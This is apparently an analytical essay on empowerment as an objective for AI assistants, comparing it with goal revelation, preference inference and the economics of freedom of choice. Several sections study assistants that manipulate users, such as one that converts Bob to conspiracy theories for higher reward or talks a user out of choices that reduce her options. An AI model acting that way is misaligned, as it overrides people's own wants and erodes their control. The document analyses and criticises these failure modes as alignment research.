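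The last link follows from the definition of empowerment as the maximum directed information over all the ways the person could behave. Her actual behaviour is one of these ways, so the directed information under it cannot exceed her empowerment.

For the drinks machine, goal revelation, realised influence and empowerment are all 0.9 bits. In richer worlds, empowerment can be far larger than the other two. Someone who pursues one of four goals in a fixed way generates at most 2 bits of influence, so an assistant that raises her empowerment from 10 bits to 20 may be adding capacity she has no use for.

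The theorem assumes that the observer, the human and the robot that assists her all see the state, and that she pursues a single goal within a fixed number of steps. The floor also requires that the goals be equally likely, that none be complete at the start, and that no trajectory attain two of them. The researchers meet the last condition by counting only the first goal that a trajectory reaches, so a customer who gets tea on her way to coffee counts as having failed to get coffee. The robot calculates attainment from a model of how the human behaves, so the guarantees apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

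### Four rooms and seven switches

Each quantity in the chain can be large while the one below it is zero. Ruiz-Serra et al. show this for empowerment and goal revelation with a world we can picture as a hall.

A human stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one of them. A board on the wall has seven switches that affect nothing else. At each of three steps, she can try a door, flip a switch or wait. A robot can either unlock the doors and freeze the switches, or lock the doors and free the switches.

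With the switches free, she can flip one of the seven switches or leave the board as it is, which gives her eight distinguishable options at each step. Three steps give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. With the doors unlocked, she can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps and stay there, or remain in the hall throughout. This gives only 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximises her empowerment locks the doors.

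| | Switches free, doors locked | Doors unlocked, switches frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, whole trajectory | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment, final state only | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Attainment of each goal | 0 | 1 |

The robot would make the same choice under the original version of empowerment, which is based only on the final state. In three steps she can produce 64 arrangements of the board (6 bits), but with the doors unlocked she can end up in only five places (2.32 bits).

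If she keeps trying the locked door of the room she wants, nothing changes, whichever room it is, so an observer learns nothing about her goal. She could use the switches to signal which room she wants, but this would reveal at most 2 bits, and she would still be in the hall.

The difference in empowerment grows with time. Over ten steps, the switches provide 30 bits and the doors only 5.36. Adding switches widens the gap further. *Is Empowerment Enough? Measuring What an Agent Can Reach and What Reaching It Is Worth* proves that the robot makes the wrong choice for any number of goals and steps, as long as there are more switches than goals.

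The example shows that empowerment can be a bad guide when an assistant has to choose between actions, though not how often it is. A defender of empowerment could object that the robot's choice is artificial, because if it could unlock the doors and free the switches at the same time, it would do both, and the human could go wherever she liked. This is true, but assistants often have to choose because time, money and space are limited.

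The human might also come to want particular patterns on the board of switches, and attainment with the switches free would then no longer be zero for all her possible goals. The preprint doesn't consider goals outside the chosen family, so its conclusion against the board holds only if the human's possible goals are limited to entering one of the four rooms. A designer could avoid the problem by leaving the switches out of the state description, which would reduce the board's empowerment to zero, but as with the pebbles, this requires deciding what matters.

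### A machine with its buttons swapped

Suppose someone rewires the drinks machine so that the tea button produces coffee and the coffee button produces tea. The customer doesn't know and keeps pressing the button for the drink she wants. Her attainment falls from 0.9 to zero, because she now gets the wrong drink nine times out of ten and no drink otherwise.

After the rewiring, empowerment remains at 0.9 bits because the two buttons still produce two distinguishable results with the same reliability. Goal revelation also stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the rewiring sees a cup of coffee and infers that she wanted tea. The floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero because it depends on attainment.

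The preprint proves a general version of this result. For any set of goals, swapping which goal leads to which outcome doesn't change goal revelation if every goal is equally likely. But every attainment becomes zero if the swap leaves no goal with its own outcome and people never attained a goal other than the one they pursued before the swap. So no formula based only on goal revelation can guarantee that people get what they want. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would have no reason to repair the machine.

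How serious this is depends on how quickly people adapt. A customer would probably notice the swap after a cup or two and start pressing the other button, which would bring her attainment back to 0.9. For someone who has adapted completely, the two machines should get the same score, and under empowerment they do. But adapting to two swapped buttons is much easier than adapting to a keyboard with all its letters rearranged. For the swapped machine, as for the Rubik's cube, empowerment reflects what the person could do if she knew how.

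Goal revelation may still be useful for monitoring. The preprint gives another floor that allows goals to overlap and that the operator of a service could estimate from its records. Let $p$ be the share of interactions in which users attained the goal they were pursuing. Let $q$ be the average share of all the goals that an interaction satisfied, whether or not the user wanted them. This is how often an interaction would satisfy a goal picked at random. If all the goals are equally likely, goal revelation is at least

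$$d(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Suppose a service has four possible goals, users attain the one they want 90% of the time ($p = 0.9$), and the average interaction satisfies 1.2 goals. Then $q = 1.2/4 = 0.3$, and the floor is 1.15 bits. If $p$ later fell towards $q$, the floor would fall towards zero, and the operator would know that users were doing hardly better than chance.

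The researchers suggest that such a measure could help detect a gradual loss of human control over AI systems. An operator would need to record what users were trying to do, and would have to check $p$ as well as the floor, because the floor would still be 0.42 bits if users always got one of the three other things instead of what they wanted. The researchers warn against using the measure to train a system, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

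### How often do the measures disagree?

The researchers designed the hall and the drinks machine so that the measures would give different results. To see what happens in less contrived worlds, they also generated 50,000 states at random, in 1,000 environments of 50 states each. The horizon was one step, so each state was a table of the probabilities that each of eight actions would lead to each of five outcomes. The simulated human wanted one of the five outcomes and took the action most likely to produce it.

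The average state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. This ordering held in every state, as the theorem requires. Goal revelation was far below its maximum of 2.32 bits, mostly because noise often led different actions to the same outcome, which reduced it by 1.69 bits on average. In about a third of the states, two or more goals called for the same action, so even a perfect observer could not have told them apart. This reduced goal revelation by a further 0.14 bits.

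The researchers then ranked the 50 states in each environment by each measure. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Measures | Average rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.58 | not reported |

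The correlation of 0.58 matters most to someone who wants to use empowerment in place of attainment, because in this simulation the floor ranks states in the same order as average attainment. A correlation of this size means that empowerment and average attainment agree on which of two states is better about 79% of the time.

*Is Empowerment Enough?* describes the agreement on the best state as close to a coin flip, which understates it, because two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a top state only 2% of the time. When the measures disagreed, the gap also tended to be small. The state with the most goal revelation was, on average, at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment, and the state with the highest floor was at the 96.4th percentile for goal revelation.

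The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was weaker in larger worlds, dropping from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

The researchers acknowledge that the design of the simulation favours agreement. The human might want any of the outcomes, so these worlds contain nothing like the seven switches. The human also knows which action is most likely to produce each outcome, so nothing resembles the swapped buttons. Adding either feature could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The researchers think the switches are closer to ordinary life, because people's goals are few and coarse compared with the number of states the world can be in. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust lies.

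## Why would anyone leave preferences out?

The robot in the hall locks the doors and frees the switches because it takes no account of where the human wants to go. The obvious remedy is to find out what she wants and help her get it. Defenders of value-free measures argue that this is harder and riskier than it sounds, because nobody can infer what people want from their behaviour, wants change, and a helper scored on satisfying wants can raise its score by changing them. Some add that the helper doesn't need to know what she wants, because control over the future serves almost any goal.

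### Telling goals from mistakes

We can learn whether the robot wanted to reach the charger by repairing its jammed wheel, but only if we assume that it tries to get what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without any such assumption.

They split an agent into two parts. The reward function $R$ measures how much the agent values each action in each state. The planner $p$ turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives the agent's policy, $p(R) = \pi$. The observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, and has to work out $p$ and $R$ from it.

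Suppose the robot heads for cell 8 from wherever it starts. At least four explanations fit:

| What the robot values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Being in cell 8 | It takes the best route |
| Being anywhere except cell 8 | It does the worst it can by its own values |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed routine |
| Each move it makes, for its own sake | It takes the move it values most at that moment |

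All four predict the same moves in every situation, so watching for longer doesn't help us tell them apart. In fact, any reward function fits the behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor doesn't help either. As in the formula for universal intelligence, the simplest explanation is the one with the shortest program, which here has to describe the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour. "It values nothing and follows this routine" is hardly longer than that description, so it is one of the simplest explanations available. Reversing both the robot's values and the way it uses them predicts the same behaviour and makes the explanation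 only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent's goals from their exact opposite.

The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than the silly ones. They support this with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce many such details, and people also disagree about which choices are irrational.

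Mistakes about goals can do a lot of damage. Suppose an assistant must press one of two buttons, one worth 1 to its user and the other −1, and can't tell which is which. If it always presses the left button, it may fall 2 points short of the best result. If it tosses a coin, it falls short by 1 point on average whichever button is the good one, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem to the same effect: whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function for which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

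Empowerment seems to avoid the problem, because calculating it requires only knowledge of what actions lead to. But people routinely judge each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they can't have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and which choices are sensible. Even the weak assumption that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want would rule out the reversed explanation.

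Such assumptions can be wrong. A common one is that people's errors are random. Under this assumption, someone who leaves home too late every Friday and misses the bus would seem to prefer walking. Asking her what she wants would help, but her answer is also behaviour, and believing it requires another assumption.

Empowerment also requires assumptions that behaviour can't justify. Someone has to decide whether the arrangement of ten pebbles counts as part of the state. To credit the owner of a Rubik's cube only with the arrangements she knows how to produce, we need to know her planner, which we can't identify from her behaviour any more than we can identify her reward function. The fact that behaviour can't identify a reward function is a good reason to admit that inferring wants takes assumptions, but it favours empowerment less than it first appears to.

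### Wants that have not formed yet

Even an assistant that knew exactly what someone wants today might not know what she will want next year. If it keeps her options open, she can decide when the time comes.

When someone's future wants are uncertain, how well counting options works depends on how likely she is to want each one. Suppose a cook must choose a menu for a guest who arrives next week and will want one of eight dishes. If all eight are equally likely, every extra dish adds the same chance of pleasing her, so counting dishes is a sensible way to compare menus. But suppose there is a 90% chance that she will want soup. A menu with only soup gives her no choice, or 0 bits of empowerment, but has a 90% chance of pleasing her, while a menu with the other seven dishes gives her 2.81 bits but has only a 10% chance. Uncertainty about future wants is therefore a reason to weight options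 by how likely she is to want them, and those weights are a preference component.

People also sometimes want fewer options. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Should the assistant follow her earlier request or her later one?

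An assistant that maximised Alice's empowerment would base its decision on neither of her requests. With a horizon of one evening, it would make the fast food available, because that gives her another option. With a horizon of thirty years, it might refuse, because heart disease would take away more options than a burger adds. The designer's choice of horizon would therefore decide between Alice's conflicting requests.

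### The contented slave

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin found a deeper problem with measures based on wants. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he began with the idea that a person is free if nothing prevents him from doing what he wants. On that definition, a person could become freer by wanting less. A slave who no longer wishes to leave would be as free as someone who can go wherever he likes, and a tyrant could liberate his subjects by training them to want only what he allows.

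Berlin later revised his definition so that freedom depends on which options are open to a person, whether or not he wants to take them. This is close to the idea behind empowerment, although Berlin thought freedom also depends on how important each option is in the person's life, not only on how many there are.

The same thing can happen to the robot. Suppose it prefers higher-numbered cells and is stuck in cell 1. If we count all eight cells as possible outcomes, its optimisation power is 0 bits. If somebody reprograms it to prefer lower-numbered cells, cell 1 becomes the best of the eight outcomes and its optimisation power rises to 3 bits, even though its wheels are still locked. Its empowerment stays at zero.

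People can stop wanting what they can't have even when no tyrant is involved. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what is possible through a process the person doesn't control or notice, which he contrasted with deliberately training oneself to want less. When people's wants have shrunk in this way, their satisfaction is weak evidence that their circumstances are good. Elster's response was to distinguish autonomous wants from other wants, though he had no full definition of autonomy.

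### An assistant that changes what people want

Carroll and his co-authors describe the same problem for an AI system that can influence its user. In their model, the user has a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how she judges events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the assistant's actions can move her from one cognitive state to another. If the assistant maximises her reward as she experiences it at each moment, its objective is

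$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\theta_t$ is her cognitive state at step $t$ and $H$ is the horizon.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates them, so the first one gives a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one gives a reward of 100. With a horizon of three steps or more, the assistant gets the most reward by converting him, although he would initially have wanted it never to do so. They prove more generally that, in a class of simple models with two cognitive states, an assistant with a long enough horizon will change the user's state if her long-run average reward would then be higher than the best she could get without the change.

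Using a person's initial preferences instead doesn't solve the problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep him believing in them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

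Carroll and his co-authors compare eight objectives and find a problem with each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | The assistant converts Bob |
| Final reward | The user as she ends up | Converting Bob pays off even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | It locks in old wants, or pushes the poet into a life he hates |
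| Natural shifts | The user as she would have become without the assistant | It still pushes the poet, and can't help people improve on their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, with no influence on her wants allowed | There is often nothing useful left to do |
| Myopic reward | The user now, with no thought for later | It recommends clickbait, which pleases her briefly and costs her trust |
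| Privileged reward | One version that the designer selects | The designer has to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user that could exist | Inaction may be the only option that none of them rejects |

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows the assistant to act only if every possible version of the user would find the result at least as good as if it had done nothing. Bob's two versions disagree completely, so the assistant has to leave him alone. This is reasonable for conspiracy theories, but it would be a poor rule for a teacher. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence seems desirable. We therefore can't always tell from the model's formal structure which kinds of influence are legitimate.

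These toy examples show only that each objective *can* fail. But in the model, the assistant already knows every reward function and how each action would change the user, so better information about her preferences wouldn't remove the problem.

Uncertainty about what a person wants can give an assistant more reason to manipulate her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an assistant that assigns a small probability to the idea that whatever a person pursues after manipulation is what she really wants. Suppose this probability is 1%. If the assistant leaves her alone, she will score 10 points by her original goals. If it manipulates her, she will score 9.95 by those goals but 20 by her new ones, which are very easy to satisfy. The expected score from manipulation is 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 20, or about 10.05, which is more than 10, so the assistant would manipulate her even though it is 99% sure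 that the new goals are not what she really wants.

Empowerment has an advantage here, because converting Bob doesn't alter what his actions can bring about and so doesn't directly change his score. But an assistant that maximised his empowerment over many years would still have a motive to influence what he wants, because his wants affect his choices, and his choices affect how many options he has later. If he held the voucher for eight meals, the assistant would have a reason to persuade him that he isn't hungry.

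### Does every goal depend on control?

Someone who wants to compose symphonies and someone who wants to breed tulips can both use money, health and free time. Some things are useful for a wide range of goals, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Defenders of empowerment sometimes conclude that an assistant doesn't need to know whether it is helping the composer or the gardener, because either one will get what they want if the assistant gives them enough control over the future.

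Gaining control first works better for people who look further ahead. In the usual model, a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward now, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward 50 steps away has about 0.5% of its full weight, so enjoying something today may be better than almost any investment. If $\gamma$ is 0.999, the same reward keeps about 95% of its weight, so it makes sense to spend the early steps acquiring the means to get later rewards. The convergence argument is that as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the best plans for most goals come to resemble the best plan for gaining control.

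Defenders of empowerment accept that short-term pleasures don't fit this pattern, and suggest that an assistant could learn about those from people and use empowerment for the long run. They also see a danger in teaching an AI system people's long-term values directly. They think the values that differ most from empowerment are the most likely to change as humanity does, so the system might fix in place values that people would otherwise have outgrown.

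The values that empowerment leaves out may be the ones that matter most. Two civilisations could have equal control over a galaxy, and these values would determine whether each filled it with happy people or with paperclips. We can expect our descendants' values to differ from ours and still care a lot about *how* they differ.

Another difficulty is that the plans resemble each other mainly at the beginning. After years of saving, the composer buys a piano and the gardener buys a field, and an assistant that knows only about control can't tell which purchase is right. People also give up control on purpose, as when a protester chains herself to a tree.

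One response is that much of what looks like spending exchanges one kind of control for another. Dinner with friends costs money, but it strengthens friendships that may be useful later. This doesn't cover an expensive meal eaten alone, and it seems a strange explanation of why people have dinner with friends. A better response is that an assistant that really empowered the composer would give her power over the assistant itself, so she could tell it to let her buy the piano. But if the purchase would reduce her empowerment, the assistant would still have a reason to talk her out of giving the order.

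Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions how much convergence anyone has shown. He is writing about the claim that AI systems will seek power over humanity, but some of his objections apply here too. He separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, a person who finds control useful for each of her goals may not want an assistant to maximise it at the expense of everything else.

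Thorstad also criticises the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which say that keeping more options open is optimal under most ways of assigning rewards to states. Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. The theorems imply that entering a room is usually optimal, because the rooms contain more options. Thorstad adds a "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that going there is usually optimal. One could object that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this requires judging which differences matter, and then the number of states alone no longer determines which choice is best.

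It also doesn't follow that most *likely* goals favour keeping options open. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives an equally valid reward function, but that doesn't mean he was equally likely to have it. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. How well control serves people's goals therefore depends on which goals they tend to have.

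### Present wants and possible wants

A measure can have a preference component without relying on what a person actually wants. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, agree that human preferences change and that nobody can identify them from behaviour. The robot in their design therefore works with a wide family of goals that people might have, rather than forming beliefs about what anyone currently wants. Each goal is a set of states that someone might want to reach, and every possible course of events must fulfil at least one goal.

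Changing wants and manipulation are good reasons not to rely on a person's present preferences alone, but they aren't objections to a goal family of this kind. The family can include wants she hasn't formed yet, and the robot can't raise her score merely by persuading her to swap one goal in the family for another. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is an objection to inferring her goals from behaviour alone, but a designer can still specify a range of possible goals. However, Heitzig and Potham's robot also needs assumptions about how rationally people pursue those goals, and behaviour alone can't confirm those assumptions.

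Convergence comes closer to making a preference component unnecessary. If control served all long-run goals equally well, an assistant with a long enough horizon could ignore the differences between them. But in this argument, control is good because it helps people get what they want, so getting what they want is still the standard. Someone who rejects any preference component on principle has to believe that options are worth having even if nobody would ever want to use them. That is closer to the philosopher Ian Carter's view that freedom has value apart from the particular options it contains.

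## Can options be counted without judging them?

Suppose Jill, a new graduate, becomes a civil engineer, the career she wanted most. In one version, she could have chosen from many good careers, and in another, civil engineering was the only one open to her. Economists have traditionally judged a set of options by the one the person picks, so they would say Jill does equally well in both. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, uses her case to introduce the opposing view, that options can be worth having even if nobody takes them.

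The economist Amartya Sen is the best-known defender of that view. His *Freedom of Choice* (1987) separates the intrinsic value of freedom from its instrumental role as a means to other things. If freedom has intrinsic value, it makes sense to ask how much of it a person has without first asking what she wants. Economists and philosophers have since argued about whether anyone can answer that question, mostly without discussing robots or empowerment.

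### From three axioms to a count

A menu, in this literature, is a set of options from which a person will pick exactly one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms, or conditions that any acceptable ranking should meet:

- *Anonymity*: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom. Someone who can only have tea is exactly as free as someone who can only have coffee.
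- *Strict monotonicity*: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare, and neither does removing an option that they share.

None of these conditions involves counting, and anonymity and monotonicity only concern menus with one or two options. But the conditions together determine how any two menus compare.

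We can see why by first comparing menus of the same size. {tea} offers as much freedom as {milk} by anonymity. If we add coffee to both, {tea, coffee} ties with {milk, coffee} by independence. Anonymity also makes {coffee} tie with {juice}, so if we add milk to both, {milk, coffee} ties with {milk, juice}. So {tea, coffee} ties with {milk, juice}, although the two menus share no options. We can repeat these steps for menus of three options, then four, and so on, so menus of equal size always tie.

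The axioms also rank menus of different sizes. By monotonicity, {tea, coffee} beats {tea}. Adding milk to both preserves the ranking, so {tea, coffee, milk} beats {tea, milk}. Since all menus of two tie, any menu of three beats any menu of two, and the same argument applies to larger menus. The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is therefore the one that counts the options, a rule Pattanaik and Xu themselves called a "naive principle".

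In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. If we treat those states as the options on a menu, empowerment ranks situations exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms require, so an objection to the axioms is also an objection to empowerment. As Foster notes, the economist Walter Bossert pointed out in 2000 that Pattanaik and Xu assume people always get the option they choose. Empowerment doesn't need that assumption, so the two approaches differ once there is noise.

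Foster weakened the axioms one at a time to find out which matters most. If we require only that a second option never reduces freedom, just one other ranking becomes possible, on which all menus offer the same freedom. Suppose we also weaken independence, so that adding the same option to two menus may turn a strict ranking into a tie but may not reverse it. This allows rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of three, a menu of 300 careers offers no more freedom than a menu of three. All these rankings still ignore what the options are, so Foster concludes that anonymity is the key axiom.

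### Three dreadful options

Sen objected to anonymity. In his example, which Foster retells, one menu's three options are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another's are "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Counting gives both menus the same score, but Sen found it hard to believe that they offer the same freedom.

We can accept Sen's objection and keep the other two axioms. For example, we could give each excellent option a weight of 3 and each dreadful one a weight of 1, and add up the weights. A menu of three excellent options then scores 9, and a menu of three dreadful ones scores 3. Adding an option still always helps, and adding the same option to two menus still leaves their order unchanged. Only anonymity fails, because a single excellent option now beats a single dreadful one. But someone has to choose the weights, and with these weights nine dreadful options count as much as three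 excellent ones.

A defender of counting can reply that the person with three dreadful options is badly off but no less free. Freedom is one good among several, and Sen may have confused it with welfare. I think this reply is fair if we only want to describe how much freedom somebody has. It helps much less if we want something to maximise, because an assistant that maximised the number of options would have no reason to offer anyone the excellent menu instead of the dreadful one, whether we call the difference freedom or welfare.

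Judging each menu by its best option would get Sen's example right, but would bring back the view that Jill loses nothing when all other careers close. In 1991 Sen proposed a rule that takes account of both the quality and the number of options. A menu offers at least as much freedom as a second menu if we can pair each option on the second with a different option on the first that is at least as good. By this rule the excellent menu beats the dreadful one, and also beats a menu with only the "great" option. But the rule can't rank some pairs of menus. It can't compare {great} with {bad, awful}, because "great" can be paired with only one of the two dreadful options. With five options in a strict order from best to worst, Foster puts the share of undecided comparisons at about 15%.

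### Traffic lights and religion

In a 1979 essay, *What's wrong with negative liberty*, the philosopher Charles Taylor objected to measuring freedom by counting options. He compared Britain with Albania, which had banned religion but had far fewer traffic lights. Londoners stopped at red lights many times a day, whereas most went to a place of worship once a week at most. If we only count restricted acts, Albania could come out as the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd, because religion is central to many people's lives and a minute's wait at a junction is a minor inconvenience. In his view, we can't say how free people are without judging how much the restricted acts matter.

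Ian Carter replied in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He accepted that some freedoms are more valuable than others, but argued that freedom also has "non-specific" value, which doesn't depend on the value of the particular options. Similarly, someone can be glad to have £1,000 without having anything in mind to buy, and we can say how much money she has without judging her purchases. Carter thinks we can also ask how much freedom a person has without judging how important each freedom is.

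A careful count might not favour Albania anyway. A red light delays a journey but doesn't prevent it, and a government that suppresses religion also has to control what people print, teach and say to their children. But this depends on the facts about Albania, and we can easily imagine a repressive country that the count would favour.

Carter argues that freedom has non-specific value partly because we don't know what we will want or discover, so we can't list in advance everything our freedom will be good for. This is a good reason to want more options than our present plans require but, as with the cook who doesn't know what the guest will want, it doesn't justify giving every option the same weight. Someone who thinks freedom is valuable purely for its own sake can avoid this problem, but has to accept that a million new ways to suffer make a person much freer, and that this extra freedom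 is worth something.

### What a reasonable person might choose

A compromise is to count only the options that somebody might sensibly want. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested this in *Evaluating Choice* (1982), and Pattanaik and Xu developed a version of it in *On Preference and Freedom* (1998). They start with all the preference orderings that a reasonable person in the chooser's position might have. An option counts if at least one of these orderings ranks it highest on the menu.

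Suppose Jill can become a teacher, an engineer or an unpaid assistant to a man who shouts at her. A reasonable person might choose either of the first two but would not choose the third while the others are available, so her score is 2. If a reasonable person might choose any of the options, this rule gives the same result as a simple count.

The rule has an advantage over measures based on what the person wants, because under it Berlin's contented slave doesn't become free by losing the wish to leave. A reasonable person in his position might want to leave, so leaving still counts as an option he lacks.

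It doesn't fully answer Sen, however, because the rule removes dreadful options only when there is something better on the menu. If the only options are "bad", "awful" and "dismal", reasonable people may disagree about which is the least dreadful. Each option is then somebody's first choice, so the dreadful menu scores 3, the same as the excellent one.

It also requires a list of reasonable preferences, and someone could easily leave out those of the people who rake gravel gardens. Someone still has to make a judgement, now about the people who might choose the options rather than the options themselves. In the terms used for empowerment, the set of reasonable orderings is a preference component, even though it may not include the preferences of the person in question.

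### Menus and future tastes

The economist David Kreps studied menus to find out what we can infer about someone who likes to keep her options open, rather than to measure freedom.

One of Foster's examples shows the pattern. Kamala watches Bollywood films. On some evenings she loves dance scenes and dislikes fights, and on others it is the reverse. She has to decide which films to have available before she knows what mood she will be in. Foster scores three films for each mood, and we can add up the best score that each selection offers:

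| Films available | Best score if she wants dancing | Best score if she wants fights | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance film | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Mixed film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fight film | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dance film and mixed film | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Dance film and fight film | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| All three | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Having both the dance film and the fight film to choose from is worth more to her than having either alone, because her taste depends on her mood. If her taste were fixed, the pair would be only as good as the better film. The mixed film adds nothing to the pair, since she wouldn't watch it in either mood.

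Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, proved a kind of converse. Suppose we know only how someone ranks menus, and nothing about her moods. Assume there are finitely many options, she can compare any two menus, and her comparisons are consistent. Kreps needs two further conditions. One is that a menu is never worse than a smaller menu it contains. The other is that if adding some options to a menu is worth nothing to her, adding them is still worth nothing after other options have been added. For example, if the mixed film is no use to Kamala when she already has the other two, it must still be no use when she also has a documentary.

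If her ranking meets these conditions, there is a list $T$ of possible future tastes, and a score $U_t(x)$ for each option $x$ under each taste $t$, such that she ranks every menu $M$ by

$$V(M) = \sum_{t\in T}\, \max_{x\in M} U_t(x).$$

She behaves *as if* she added up the value of the best available option under each of several tastes she might have later, as in the table.

The conditions exclude people like Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. She prefers a smaller menu to one with the same options plus unhealthy food. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to cover people who, like her, sometimes want to commit themselves in advance.

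Pattanaik and Xu's ranking of menus by size meets the conditions of Kreps's theorem. A larger menu is never worse than a smaller one that it contains. Adding options to a menu is worth nothing only if they are already on it, and adding them is still worth nothing if the menu grows, because they remain on it. By the theorem, someone who ranks menus by counting options therefore behaves as if she were adding up each menu's value across her possible future tastes.

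### The goals behind a count

We can write these tastes down. Consider an agent in a deterministic world, and imagine that it wants to end up in exactly one state, $x$, and doesn't care about anything else. Its score is 1 if it ends in $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. From its present state $s$, the best score that it can attain is

$$v_x(s) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it can reach } x \text{ within the horizon,}\\ 0 & \text{if it can't.}\end{cases}$$

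If we add up these scores over every state in the world, each reachable state contributes 1 and each unreachable state contributes 0. The total is the number of reachable states:

$$N(s) = \sum_x v_x(s).$$

This has the same form as Kreps's sum, with one taste for each state. The number of reachable states therefore equals the total success of an imaginary group of equally weighted agents, one for each state, who each want to reach only their own state.

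The robot in the room of eight cells shows the effect of equal weights. In two steps it can get from cell 2 to every cell except 8, and from cell 3 to every cell except 5. It can reach seven cells from either, so its empowerment is 2.81 bits in both places. But if the charger is in cell 8, cell 3 is the better place to wait. We could account for this by giving the goal "be in cell 8" a weight of 10 and leaving the others at 1. Cell 2 would then score 7 and cell 3 would score 16. The plain count can't distinguish between cells 2 and 3 because it gives the goal of being in cell 8 the same weight as the goal of being in cell 5.

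Foster describes a different group of agents that produces the same ranking. Suppose a person might rank the options in any order, all orders are equally likely, and her utility from an option is the number of options ranked at or below it, including itself. With three options, her expected utility is 2 from any menu of one, about 2.67 from any menu of two, and 3 from the full menu. Larger menus are always better and menus of equal size tie, which is Pattanaik and Xu's ranking. Foster takes the result to show how unrealistic the implicit assumptions of counting are, because we nearly always know *something* about what people are likely to want.

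Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's *A Theory of Diversity* (2002) proposes a more flexible formula. It gives a weight to each attribute that options may have, and scores a set of options by the total weight of the attributes that at least one of them has. Suppose "goes by rail" and "goes by road" each weigh 1, and being a particular vehicle weighs 0.1. A red train and a blue train score 1.2 together, because the rail attribute they share counts only once, but a red train and a bus score 2.2. This fits the intuition that a second train adds less choice than a bus does. If we read each attribute as a goal, such as "go by rail", the formula is another sum over possible wants.

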